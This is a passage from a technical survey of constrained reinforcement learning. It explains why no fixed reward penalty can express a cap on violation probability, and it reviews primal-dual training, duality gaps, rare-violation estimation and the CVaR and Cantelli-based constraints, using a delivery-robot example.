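On a plot of reward against violation probability, the straight line from the slow route to the fast route has a height of 7.6 at a probability of 0.04, and the middle route, at 7, lies below it. A rate can single out only policies on the outer edge of the plot's convex hull, so no rate can single out the middle route. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) acknowledges this limit for one of its baselines, which trains agents with five different weights on ethical violations. Training with more weights would find more policies on the edge,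 but none below it.

If the robot may choose its route at random, it doesn't need the middle route. Taking the fast route in 40% of episodes gives the same violation probability of 0.04 and earns 7.6.

A different kind of reward could select the middle route, for example by adding a bonus of 100 for taking it, but the designer would first have to work out that the middle route is the right one. For the coin toss, even a bonus designed specifically for that case fails.

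### The general argument

Subtracting λ per violation is only one way to build a reward. A designer could also penalise late violations more heavily, penalise the square of the number of collisions, or add a bonus for certain routes, and one argument covers all of these rewards.

Let G(τ) be the total that the reward assigns to a trajectory τ, and let Pr(τ | π) be the probability of that trajectory under the policy π. The expected return is

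V(π) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · G(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. It is linear in the probabilities, which means that averaging two sets of probabilities also averages the expected returns.

A mixture that follows π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise averages their trajectory probabilities in just this way, so its score is an average too, like its violation probability:

V(mixture) = q · V(π₁) + (1 − q) · V(π₂)

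Now suppose the mixture is optimal and q is strictly between 0 and 1. Neither π₁ nor π₂ can score higher than the mixture. But if their scores differed, the higher one would be above the average, so the two scores must be equal. Both π₁ and π₂ are therefore optimal.

The delivery robot's best policy under the cap is to toss a coin between the fast route, which breaks the cap, and a route that earns too little. Any reward that makes this coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take the fast route every time, so no reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy.

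The argument holds however the designer computes the total G(τ), as long as each trajectory has a fixed total and the agent maximises the average. The total may be discounted or not, and it may depend on the time, a violation flag or the entire history of the episode.

The delivery robot example generalizes to any problem with finitely many states, actions and steps in which the cap binds, meaning that some policy that breaks the cap earns more than every policy that meets it. In such a problem, an optimal policy under the cap must have a violation probability of exactly δ. If the probability were lower, the agent could mix in a little of the higher-earning policy and earn more without breaking the cap. A deterministic policy can therefore be optimal under the cap only if its violation probability is exactly δ. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so this can happen for only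 finitely many values of δ.

For every other binding cap, all the capped optima are randomized. But every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that randomizes could make all its random choices before the episode starts, so its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it is optimal too. So every reward has at least one optimal policy that is not a capped optimum.

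### The scalarization fallacy

Szepesvári credits Eitan Altman's 1999 book with showing that an optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, and that some CMDPs have no equivalent MDP with the same states and actions. The book also shows that, with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

Szepesvári's own contribution was to name and explain a tempting mistake, "the scalarization fallacy". The mistake is to calculate a CMDP's best multiplier λ*, which is the shadow price of its constraint, use it to combine the rewards into one, and expect any solution of the resulting MDP to solve the CMDP. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some CMDPs no deterministic policy is optimal. The CMDP's solution is then only one of infinitely many optimal policies for the combined reward.

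He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are 0 whatever she does, so Bob's strategy alone gives her no reason to randomise. She should randomise because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other choice. Similarly, a fixed λ gives the robot no reason to toss a coin.

His two-state example shows another difference between CMDPs and ordinary MDPs. The agent starts in a left state with probability β and in a right state otherwise. In the left state it can stay, which earns 0, or move right, which earns 1 in the main reward but −1 in a second reward. Starting in the right state earns 1 in both. Only one step counts, and the second reward must average at least 0. If β = 0.75, an agent in the left state should move right with probability 1/3, because

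0.75 · (−1/3) + 0.25 · 1 = 0

If β = 0.6, the agent should move right with probability 2/3. The best behaviour in the left state depends on how often episodes start there, even though the agent can see where it is. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues also contrast CMDPs with the two-component rewards they study. Optimal policies for two-component rewards keep many of the useful properties they have under a single reward, but optimal policies for CMDPs do not.

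*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) repeats the argument under Szepesvári's name for it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no accidents. An agent has to monitor two regions. From its base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it always chooses between its two actions with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is optimal. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current location always goes from the base to the same region, so it neglects the other. Therefore, no fixed weights on the regions can guarantee that the agent learns to monitor both.

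### Whether a tie is good enough

At λ = 40 the coin toss is optimal, but so is taking the fast route every time, which has twice the permitted violation probability. Making the coin toss optimal is therefore not enough for a reward to express the cap. A reward of 0 for everything would also do that, since it makes every policy optimal.

In the monitoring task, the shadow price of each region's requirement is 1. If the agent earns 1 at the base, the combined reward with these weights is 1 in every location. The "correct" reward is therefore constant, so the comparison with a constant reward is fair.

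*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a limit on discounted risk. The agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward and leads to failure. Under the limit, the best policy takes the dangerous action with probability 0.1. That policy is optimal under a penalty for failure only if the penalty is exactly 10, and then every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems that allow some risk.

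The right λ is still useful because it identifies the policies to mix. CARL, the algorithm in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025), finds the best λ, then finds the deterministic policies that tie under it, and then combines them into a stochastic policy. The last step has to use the limits again because the tied policies all score the same under the combined reward.

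### Infinite penalties

If the penalty for a collision is infinite, every policy with a positive violation probability has an expected reward of minus infinity. The robot therefore takes the slow route. An infinite penalty enforces a cap of 0, and it makes a 5% risk of collision as bad as a certain one. If every available policy carries some risk, they all have the same expected reward, so the reward can't rank them.

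Shakerinava and colleagues formalize an infinitely bad outcome by assuming that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. The resulting reward has two components, and the second matters only when the first is tied. Safety therefore takes strict priority, so the robot would again take the slow route.

No other two-component reward would make the coin toss uniquely optimal. A mixture's two expected values are the averages of its parts' values. If one part ranks above the other, it also ranks above the mixture, so a mixture can be optimal only if both its parts are also optimal.

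### A reward that depends on the violation probability

A designer could subtract 1,000 from a policy's score whenever its violation probability is above 0.05. The slow route then scores 6, the coin toss 8 and the fast route −990, and the coin toss is the only optimal policy.

This works because the score is no longer linear in the probabilities of trajectories. Suppose the robot takes the fast route and delivers its parcel without touching anyone. The same trajectory earns 10 if the robot's policy is to toss a coin, but −990 if its policy is always to take the fast route. This "reward" restates the original constraint, and an environment cannot calculate it from the episode alone, because it depends on what the robot would do in other episodes.

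In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study objectives that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, a broad class that includes CMDPs. They prove that for some of these objectives no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies. Their proof also starts from the fact that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. There may be no such policy when the objective is to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible.

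They show that it is enough to change the reward during training and average over the policies the agent learns along the way, though the title of their paper may suggest that a single reward is enough.

### Smooth trade-offs

In the example where a violation probability of p earns 10√p, a rate of 22.4 selects only p = 0.05. The impossibility argument doesn't apply because the capped optimum is not a mixture of other policies. Mixing loses reward here. An agent that takes a risk of 0.10 in half of its episodes and no risk in the rest earns 1.58, compared with 2.24 for a risk of 0.05 in every episode.

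But the designer had to solve the capped problem to find this rate, λ, and so already knew enough to choose the right policy without it. Whenever the danger of the actions changes, the designer has to solve the problem again to update λ, while the cap stays the same.

### A coin in the state

The delivery robot could see the result of a fair coin toss before it chooses a route. The coin is then part of the state, and the designer can subtract 100 from the reward for taking the fast route on tails. The only optimal policy is to take the fast route on heads and the slow route on tails. This policy is deterministic and has a reward of 8 and a violation probability of 0.05.

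This does not contradict the proof. The designer chose the coin's odds so that the new state gives the robot a deterministic policy with a violation probability of exactly 0.05, which is one of the exceptions. The reward contains the solution to one particular capped problem, but the number 0.05 appears nowhere in it. If collisions on the fast route are twice as common as the designer assumed, the robot still takes that route on heads, and its violation probability is 0.10. If they are half as common, the cap would allow the fast route in every episode, but the robot still takes the slow one on tails and gives up 2 units of expected reward.

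### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. If a reward only has to produce the right optimal policy, they write, the question of what rewards can express becomes "rather trivial". They therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. They add that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also compare imperfect ones correctly.

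Their version of a constrained objective ranks every policy that meets the requirement above every policy that misses it. It ranks the policies that meet the requirement by their main reward, and the rest by how close they come to meeting it. For the delivery robot, policies therefore improve as p rises from 0 to 0.5. Just above 0.5 they become worse than even the slow route, and they keep getting worse up to p = 1. The expected value of a single reward is a straight line in p, so it cannot rise and then drop.

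Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for problems with discounted rewards. If one reward gives the same ranking as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. The single reward must use the same states, actions and discount factor as the original problem. They compare the result to John Harsanyi's theorem in social choice theory that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

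A single reward can express a constrained objective only in degenerate cases, because a constrained objective is not a weighted sum. The degenerate cases are those where every policy meets the requirement, no policy can exceed it, or the two rewards already rank all policies the same way.

This stricter standard also rules out the smooth example. At a rate of 22.4, a policy with a 6% violation probability scores 1.11, while one with a 1% violation probability scores 0.78. The capped optimum still scores highest, but the reward ranks a policy that breaks the cap above one that respects it. An agent that fails to find the optimum could therefore end up with a policy that breaks the cap.

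A more recent review, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), treats ranking policies as one natural way to define a preference, but not the only one. It also notes that rewards have historically been used largely for computational reasons, because a reward that depends only on the current situation suits dynamic programming. The review restates the theorem of Bowling and colleagues that such a reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Strictly preferring the coin toss to both of its routes must therefore violate at least one of these axioms.

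### When one reward is enough

The original reward is enough if the cap does not bind, meaning that the policy with the highest reward already has a violation probability of at most δ. That policy is then also the best one within the cap.

Several policies may tie for the highest reward, including some that break the cap. In a finite problem, the designer can then add a penalty for violations that is smaller than the reward gap between the best deterministic policies and the next best. With this penalty, the agent picks the safest of the highest-reward policies.

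A fixed rate also works if a deterministic policy on the edge of the plot has a violation probability of exactly δ. Suppose the robot has an extra route with a reward of 9 and a violation probability of 0.05. Any λ between 20 and 60 then makes this route the only optimal choice, and it is also the capped optimum. But if the designer tightens the cap to 0.04, the capped optimum is to take the extra route in 80% of episodes and the slow route in the rest, and no reward makes that mixture the only optimal choice.

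The most important exception is a cap of 0 in a finite problem. Assume that at least one policy has no risk. Let R₀ be the highest expected reward of any policy without risk, R_max the highest expected reward of any policy at all, and p_min the smallest non-zero violation probability of any deterministic policy. Choose a penalty per violation of

λ > (R_max − R₀)/p_min

A deterministic policy with some risk then scores at most R_max − λp_min, which is less than R₀. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and any risky policy in the mixture brings the average below R₀. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those with no risk and a reward of R₀, which are the capped optima.

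The same proof works for a cap equal to the lowest achievable risk, with p_min replaced by the gap between the lowest and next-lowest risks. Moskovitz and colleagues make the related point that when an agent is trained with a threshold close to the highest or lowest achievable value, one reward dominates and the solution is close to that of an ordinary MDP.

### How large the penalty has to be

For the delivery robot, the formula gives λ > (10 − 6)/0.10 = 40. If the fast route leads to a collision in only one episode in a million, it gives

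λ > 4/0.000001 = 4,000,000

This penalty is hard to learn from because it is much larger than the robot's ordinary rewards, which are between 6 and 10. In 100,000 episodes on the fast route, the robot has about a 90% chance of seeing no collision. Its average reward would then be 10, and the fast route would appear better. A single collision would lower the average to about −30. The route's true expected reward with this penalty is 6, and the robot would need many millions of episodes to estimate it well.

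If risks can be arbitrarily small, as in the 10√p example, no finite penalty is enough.

The main theorem of Massiani and colleagues involves no probabilities because it covers systems whose next state is certain once the controller has acted. They assume that a system that can no longer avoid failure will fail within some fixed time T. They prove that a finite penalty is enough to make every optimal controller safe, and that a larger penalty does no harm. Their formula for a sufficient penalty includes a factor of 1/γᵀ because the agent discounts later penalties.

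The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earned a reward only for settling at the right distance, any positive penalty was enough. If it earned 1 whenever it was near that distance, at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because the satellite could earn this reward on its way to an unavoidable failure. When the reward instead discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, the penalty had to be about 136.

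*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar comparison to set a penalty for a learning algorithm. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. C must be large enough to make the best outcome of an unsafe action worse than the worst outcome of staying safe.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) deal with limits on a running total when chance does play a part. Like Ji and colleagues, they add the remaining safety budget to the state, and they make the cost infinite once the budget is below 0. They prove that if an optimal policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it is also the best of the policies that stay within the budget with probability 1. The requirement is again a cap of 0, here on the probability that the total exceeds the budget.

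An algorithm cannot work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues used a large number n instead. In a task where a controller balances a double pendulum, there were fewer unusually unsafe episodes when they raised n from 0 to 100. Some of these episodes came back when n was 10,000 and 100,000, although the differences were small. They blame numerical problems, since the ordinary costs were between 0 and 1. In a harder Safety Gym task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. The 2025 tests by Wagner and colleagues suggest that reaching zero risk in practice is still difficult.

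With a cap of 0, a designer can also remove dangerous actions instead of penalizing them heavily. Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, points out that a rule that must hold at every step is equivalent to a list of permitted actions for each state. If the designer knows the list, an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem. The list must also exclude actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to a state where a violation is unavoidable. No such list works for the delivery robot with a cap of 5%, because removing the fast route leaves a reward of 6, and if the route is permitted, the robot earns the most by taking it every time.

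## Training a policy to respect the cap

No fixed trade-off rate makes the delivery robot toss its coin, so most training methods for capped problems change λ as they go. The best known is the primal-dual method, which repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward minus λ times the 0/1 cost of a violation.
2. Run the policy and measure its violation probability.
3. Raise λ if the measured probability is above δ, and lower it if it is below.

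The usual update is

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured probability − δ))

where η is a step size that the designer chooses. The method gets its name from optimisation theory, which calls the policy the primal variable and λ the dual variable.

Chen and colleagues estimate the probability from a single episode. With δ = 0.05, an episode with a violation raises λ by 0.95η, and an episode without one lowers it by 0.05η, so λ stops drifting when one episode in 20 contains a violation. The designer doesn't have to search for λ by hand, which is useful because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the right value depends on transition probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know.

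### The two-route robot in training

Suppose the designer measures the violation probability exactly, retrains the robot fully in each round, sets η = 20 and starts at λ = 0.5. The slow route is better whenever λ is above 40.

| Round | λ | Best route | Violation probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Fast | 0.10 | +1 |
| 40 | 39.5 | Fast | 0.10 | +1 |
| 41 | 40.5 | Slow | 0 | −1 |
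| 42 | 39.5 | Fast | 0.10 | +1 |
| 43 | 40.5 | Slow | 0 | −1 |

From round 41 on, the robot alternates between the routes. Over any two consecutive rounds, its average violation probability is 0.05 and its average reward is 8, the same as with the coin toss. But a designer who stops after round 1,000 gets a robot that always takes the fast route, with twice the permitted violation probability, while stopping one round later gives a robot that always takes the slow route. With a smaller step size, λ stays closer to 40, but the route still switches every time λ crosses 40.

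The average meets the cap because λ accumulates the excess over it. Each round adds η times that round's excess to λ, so as long as λ never reaches 0, the total excess is the total change in λ divided by η. After 1,000 rounds λ has risen by 40, so the total excess is 40/20 = 2 and the average violation probability is 0.05 + 2/1,000 = 0.052. Since λ stays near 40, the total excess stays near 2, and the average excess shrinks towards 0 as training continues.

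Chen and colleagues prove a general version. In the long run, the violation probability averaged over training is at most δ, and the average reward is at least

R_cap − η(1 − δ)²/2 − ε

where R_cap is the highest reward under the cap and ε is how far each round's policy may fall short of the best one for the current λ. In their navigation task they used η = 0.002, which makes the middle term about 0.0009. The theorem assumes that the algorithm retrains the policy almost completely before each change in λ. In the experiments, they updated the policy only once per episode. Over 250,000 episodes, the running average of safety approached the target of 95%. A running average would look much the same whether the policy had settled or was still alternating, so this result agrees with the theorem without showing that the final policy respects the cap.

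When the policy changes only a little in each round, it also lags behind λ. In the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent has to divide its time between two regions and a base, and it should switch to a neglected region once that region's λ passes 1. In their primal-dual experiment, λ passed 1 after about 382,000 short runs of the task, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. Meanwhile λ kept rising, so the agent neglected each region for longer before correcting itself.

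### The duality gap

Let d(λ) be the highest value of J(π) − λ(P(π) − δ) over all policies π. The shadow-price calculation minimises d(λ), and the primal-dual method moves λ towards the value that gives this minimum. The duality gap is the minimum of d(λ) minus R(δ), the highest reward of any policy that respects the cap.

For the delivery robot, the slow route scores 6 + 0.05λ and the fast route scores 10 − 0.05λ. The larger of these scores, d(λ), is lowest at λ = 40, where both are 8. The coin toss also earns 8, so the gap is 0. If the robot may not randomise but can also take the middle route, which earns 7 with a violation probability of 0.04, that route scores 7.4 at λ = 40. The lowest d(λ) is still 8, but the best permitted reward is 7, so the gap is 1. The method drives λ to 40, where the robot never chooses the middle route.

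Mixtures close the gap because they fill in the straight lines between policies on the plot of reward against violation probability. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is 0 for a general class of policies when the constraints limit expected totals. It also shows that the gap is close to 0 for policies with a limited form, such as neural networks, if that form is rich enough.

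A violation probability is an expected total only when the state includes the violation flag, so the flag also matters when training a policy. Suppose that at each step of a two-step episode, the robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 but always bumps into someone. The cap is 0.05. The best mixture of policies takes both shortcuts in 5% of episodes and neither in the rest, which earns 0.10 on average. A robot that can see the flag can do the same without choosing a policy at the start of the episode and remembering it. It takes the first shortcut with probability 0.05 and the second exactly when the flag is 1.

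A robot that sees only the step number has to make its second choice independently of its first. If it takes the shortcuts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it earns p₁ + p₂, and the cap requires

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≤ 0.05

Without the flag, the policy's best choice is to take each shortcut with probability 0.0253, which earns 0.0506. The minimum of d(λ) is 0.10, at λ = 2, with or without the flag. The gap between this minimum and the best earnings under the cap is therefore 0 with the flag and about 0.049 without it.

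Schmid and colleagues proved in 2023 that the gap is 0 for a class of control problems when the state includes a binary record of whether the system is still safe. For each fixed λ, the problem is then an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. Cordiano and colleagues use the same approach for processes that never end.

For policies that see only the current state, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most κδT/(T + 1), the same as their bound on the reward lost to a step-level limit. In any episode, the 0/1 indicator of complete safety is at most the share of safe steps, so replacing the indicator with the share cannot lower d(λ). The replacement gives the problem with the looser step-level limit from their earlier proof. That problem has no duality gap, and its best reward is at most κδT/(T + 1) above R_cap. In the shortcut example, T = 1 and κ = 2, so the bound is 2 · 0.05 ·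 1/2 = 0.05, just above the true gap of 0.049. For the delivery robot, the bound is again 9.9, although the true gap is 0.

A gap can also appear when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the designer knows only a range for one probability and chooses the policy for the worst case in that range. The gap disappears if the range narrows to a single value.

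Even when the gap is 0, the method finds the right λ and the right reward but not necessarily the right policy, because several policies may tie for best at that λ. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) shows that, in its setting, the best policy at the right λ solves the capped problem if that policy is unique.

### Getting one policy out of the training

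The simplest fix for the oscillation is to keep the policies from earlier rounds and pick one at random at the start of each episode. If the delivery robot picks from the policies of rounds 41 to 1,000, it takes each route half the time, which is exactly the capped optimum. If it also picks from the first 40 rounds, its violation probability is 0.052.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that mixing policies is awkward with large networks. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer has to store every network. In a finite problem with one cap, two deterministic policies are enough for an optimal mixture, but the designer still has to find the right two and their probabilities.

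Other methods change the updates so that the latest policy settles. Suppose p, the robot's probability of taking the fast route, moves in small steps instead of jumping to the best choice. It rises while λ is below 40, and λ rises while p is above 0.5, so the two circle the solution (p = 0.5, λ = 40) without reaching it. ReLOAD, by Moskovitz and colleagues, uses "optimistic" steps, which follow an estimate of the next slope: twice the current slope minus the previous one. This makes the circle shrink.

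In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Wei and colleagues proved that the latest policy converges under two methods. One uses optimistic steps, and the other adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small penalty on the size of λ.

The delivery robot illustrates the effect of the randomness bonus. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the robot's choice, a standard measure of randomness, the best p for a given λ satisfies

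ln(p/(1 − p)) = (4 − 0.10λ)/0.1

At λ = 40 the coin toss is now the only best choice, and at λ = 39.5 the best p is 0.62 instead of 1. With η = 20, the distance between λ and 40 roughly halves in each round once λ is close, so the policy settles at the coin toss. The proof that no reward selects the coin toss still holds, because entropy depends on the whole policy and not on what happens in one episode. But the bonus has to be large enough for the step size. With a bonus a tenth as large and the same η, λ oscillates again.

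### Keeping λ after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the agent's behaviour. They add λ to the state and train one policy to act well for every value of λ. The deployed agent keeps updating λ from what happens, so λ records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements.

They prove that with probability 1 the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement, and that its average reward is close to the best possible if the step size is small. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each.

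A delivery robot built this way would update λ after each episode. If it had a collision when λ was just below 40, it would take the slow route for about the next 19 episodes. In the long run 5% of its episodes would contain a collision, but each episode's violation probability would be either 0.10 or 0, depending on recent collisions. This is acceptable if the cap limits the accident rate over many deliveries, but not if each delivery has to respect the cap given what the robot knows at the start of that delivery.

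*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state and adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a smooth function of that record. The adjustments telescope, as the changes in the violation flag do. They stay bounded, unlike the infinite penalty in Sauté RL, and the paper uses this to limit both the reward lost and the amount of violation during learning.

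### Measuring a rare violation

All these methods need an estimate of the violation probability or of how it changes with the policy. If the true probability is p and the designer runs N independent episodes, the share with a violation has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance:

(1 − p)/(pN) ≈ 1/(pN)

With p = 0.05 and N = 400 episodes, the typical error in the estimate of p is about 22% of p. With p = 0.001 and the same number of episodes, it is about 158%, and two batches in three contain no violation. Reducing the error to 22% would take about 21,000 episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the estimate of how to change the policy has the same problem, so a stricter cap also makes each training step noisier.

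Chen and colleagues compared two such estimates. With the simpler one, an episode with a violation adds nothing, so only completely safe episodes change the policy's safety. The other credits each action if the agent has been safe so far, in proportion to an estimated probability that it will stay safe until the end. This lets the agent learn from the safe part of an episode that ends up containing a violation.

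In their lunar-landing task, the lander must stay below a speed limit, and the target was for 95% of episodes to be safe. Averaged over ten training runs, 93.3% of episodes were safe with the simpler estimate and 95.3% with the other. Without a constraint, 84.3% were safe. The two constrained versions used the same cap and the same rule for λ, so the quality of the estimate probably determined whether the agent met the target.

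Testing a finished policy also takes many episodes. If the violation probability is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A cap of 0.05 therefore needs 59 clean episodes, close to the 58 that Belzner and Wirsing calculated with a different method. A cap of 0.001 needs about 3,000. If one violation occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 episodes.

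A policy also has to be much safer than the cap requires to pass reliably. One with a true violation probability of 0.0005, half the cap, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a violation. For a 90% chance, its violation probability has to be no more than about one in 28,000.

The test must use new episodes from a policy that no longer changes. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies, each with a violation probability of exactly 0.05, and keeps any that completes 59 episodes without a violation. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 63%. Primal-dual training produces a new policy in every round, so a designer can easily make this mistake by looking for a good round afterwards.

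### Smoother and stricter constraints

When a rule limits a total cost C, such as battery use or time spent in a dangerous area, the 0/1 cost records only whether C exceeded the limit ℓ. But an episode that ends just below the limit also gives information about risk. Tangri and Calliess compare two constraints that use this information. Both are stricter than the cap, so a policy that satisfies either also respects the cap.

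One limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For a cap of 5%, it requires the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to be at most ℓ. It can be calculated as

CVaR = the minimum over a of a + E[max(C − a, 0)]/δ

where the best a is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest.

The other uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. If μ is below ℓ, then

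P(C > ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To make the right-hand side at most δ, the mean has to be at least √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations below the limit. This is about 4.4 standard deviations for a cap of 5% and exactly 7 for a cap of 2%. No bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation can be tighter for every distribution.

Suppose the limit is 10, and a policy has a cost of 2 in 96% of episodes and 20 in the other 4%. Its violation probability is 4%, which is within a cap of 5%, but both stricter constraints would reject it. The worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 16.4, which is above the limit, so the policy fails the CVaR constraint. Its mean cost is 2.72 and its standard deviation is about 3.53, so Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 19%.

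In return, they can be easier to estimate. The relative variance of the CVaR constraint grows as 1/(δN) because only the worst episodes count, which means 20 episodes in a batch of 1,000 with a cap of 2%. Cantelli's inequality uses every episode with a cost above 0, so its relative variance grows only as 1/(fN), where f is the share of such episodes. This helps when the cost is battery use, since every episode uses some. It doesn't help the delivery robot if the only cost is for collisions, because then f is the violation probability. The designer would first need a graded cost, such as one that rises as the robot gets closer to people.

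### What the stricter constraints cost in practice

Tangri and Calliess built Cantelli's inequality into a training method called Canary. It needs the average of C², which is not a sum of per-step costs in the original state. They therefore add the running total y to the state. When a step adds a cost c, the square of the total rises by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

and this increase becomes the cost of the step. If the average cost is above the limit, Canary first reduces the average. If only the Cantelli constraint fails, it works on that, and it improves the reward once both constraints hold. Each update may change the policy only slightly, because the estimates come from the previous policy and are reliable only near it.

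The experiments compared Canary with other methods on three simulated tasks, with a cap of 0.02 and 30 training runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs as fast as it can on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding dangerous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy square. The violation probabilities below are averages over the second half of training.

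| Task | Constraint | Violation probability | Runs within the cap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0/1 cost | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Cantelli (Canary) | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | 0/1 cost | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli (Canary) | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 0/1 cost | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
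| IcyLake | CVaR | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli (Canary) | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |

The method that used the 0/1 cost directly exceeded the cap on average in all three tasks, even though its constraint was exact. Canary was the only method that stayed below the cap on average in every task, but it had the lowest reward of the methods in the table. On PointGoal, the CVaR method was just as reliable as Canary and got a higher reward.

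The CVaR results on EcoAnt show that a stricter constraint does not guarantee safety if training fails to satisfy it. A policy that met the CVaR constraint would have had a violation probability of at most 0.02, but these policies averaged 0.038. Canary's runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal also all failed to satisfy its Cantelli constraint, though most had a violation probability below the cap. Cantelli's guarantee did not cover those runs, which stayed below the cap because of the slack in the inequality.

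Assuming that the total cost follows a normal distribution would reduce this slack, but it can greatly underestimate the violation probability. Under that assumption, a 2% cap requires the mean to be only about two standard deviations below the limit instead of seven. Tangri and Calliess checked the assumption on policies trained with Canary. The limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in a typical EcoAnt run and 5.0 in a typical PointGoal run. A normal distribution would put the violation probabilities at around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, but the actual probabilities were about 2 million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal. At these distances, Cantelli's inequality gives conservative but valid upper bounds of about 0.026 and 0.038.

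Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on IcyLake with different caps, with 500 runs and a limit of 15. The violation probability settled at a quarter to half of each cap, a fairly steady margin. A designer could therefore train with a looser cap than the real one and test the policy on new episodes, but the policy's safety would then depend on that test.

### Staying near the cap during training

A robot that learns in the real world can cause harm while λ is still rising. Mestres and colleagues use updates that limit the violation at every stage of training. For each update, they use the policy change that ordinary training would make if it keeps the constraint satisfied or reduces the violation quickly enough. Otherwise, they use the closest change that does.

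Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe never exceeds the constraint by more than a small margin, which depends on estimation errors, and that an unsafe one approaches the same margin. To estimate a 5% violation probability to within 0.01, with a 99% confidence parameter, their formula requires about 108,000 episodes per update, and many more to estimate how the probability changes with the policy. In the walking experiment, each update used 2,048 simulated robots for 0.64 seconds each, a small part of a ten-second episode. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet the conditions of their theorems.

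They aimed for violation probabilities of at most 0.10 for a humanoid robot and 0.05 for a drone, though they trained on their per-step cost. The humanoid had to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. Over five training runs, their method had fewer episodes with a violation than a primal-dual method and about the same reward. It was also safer and better at the task than the trust-region method that Tangri and Calliess had used with the 0/1 cost. On the drone task, their method kept the violation rate low throughout training, while ordinary training reached a higher return with more violations.

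They then ran the policies on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These runs were demonstrations, and they did not measure a violation rate. At 95% confidence, 59 flights without a violation would be enough to support the drone's 5% cap, and 29 runs without a violation would be enough to support the humanoid's 10% cap.

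### Bounds that cover every policy

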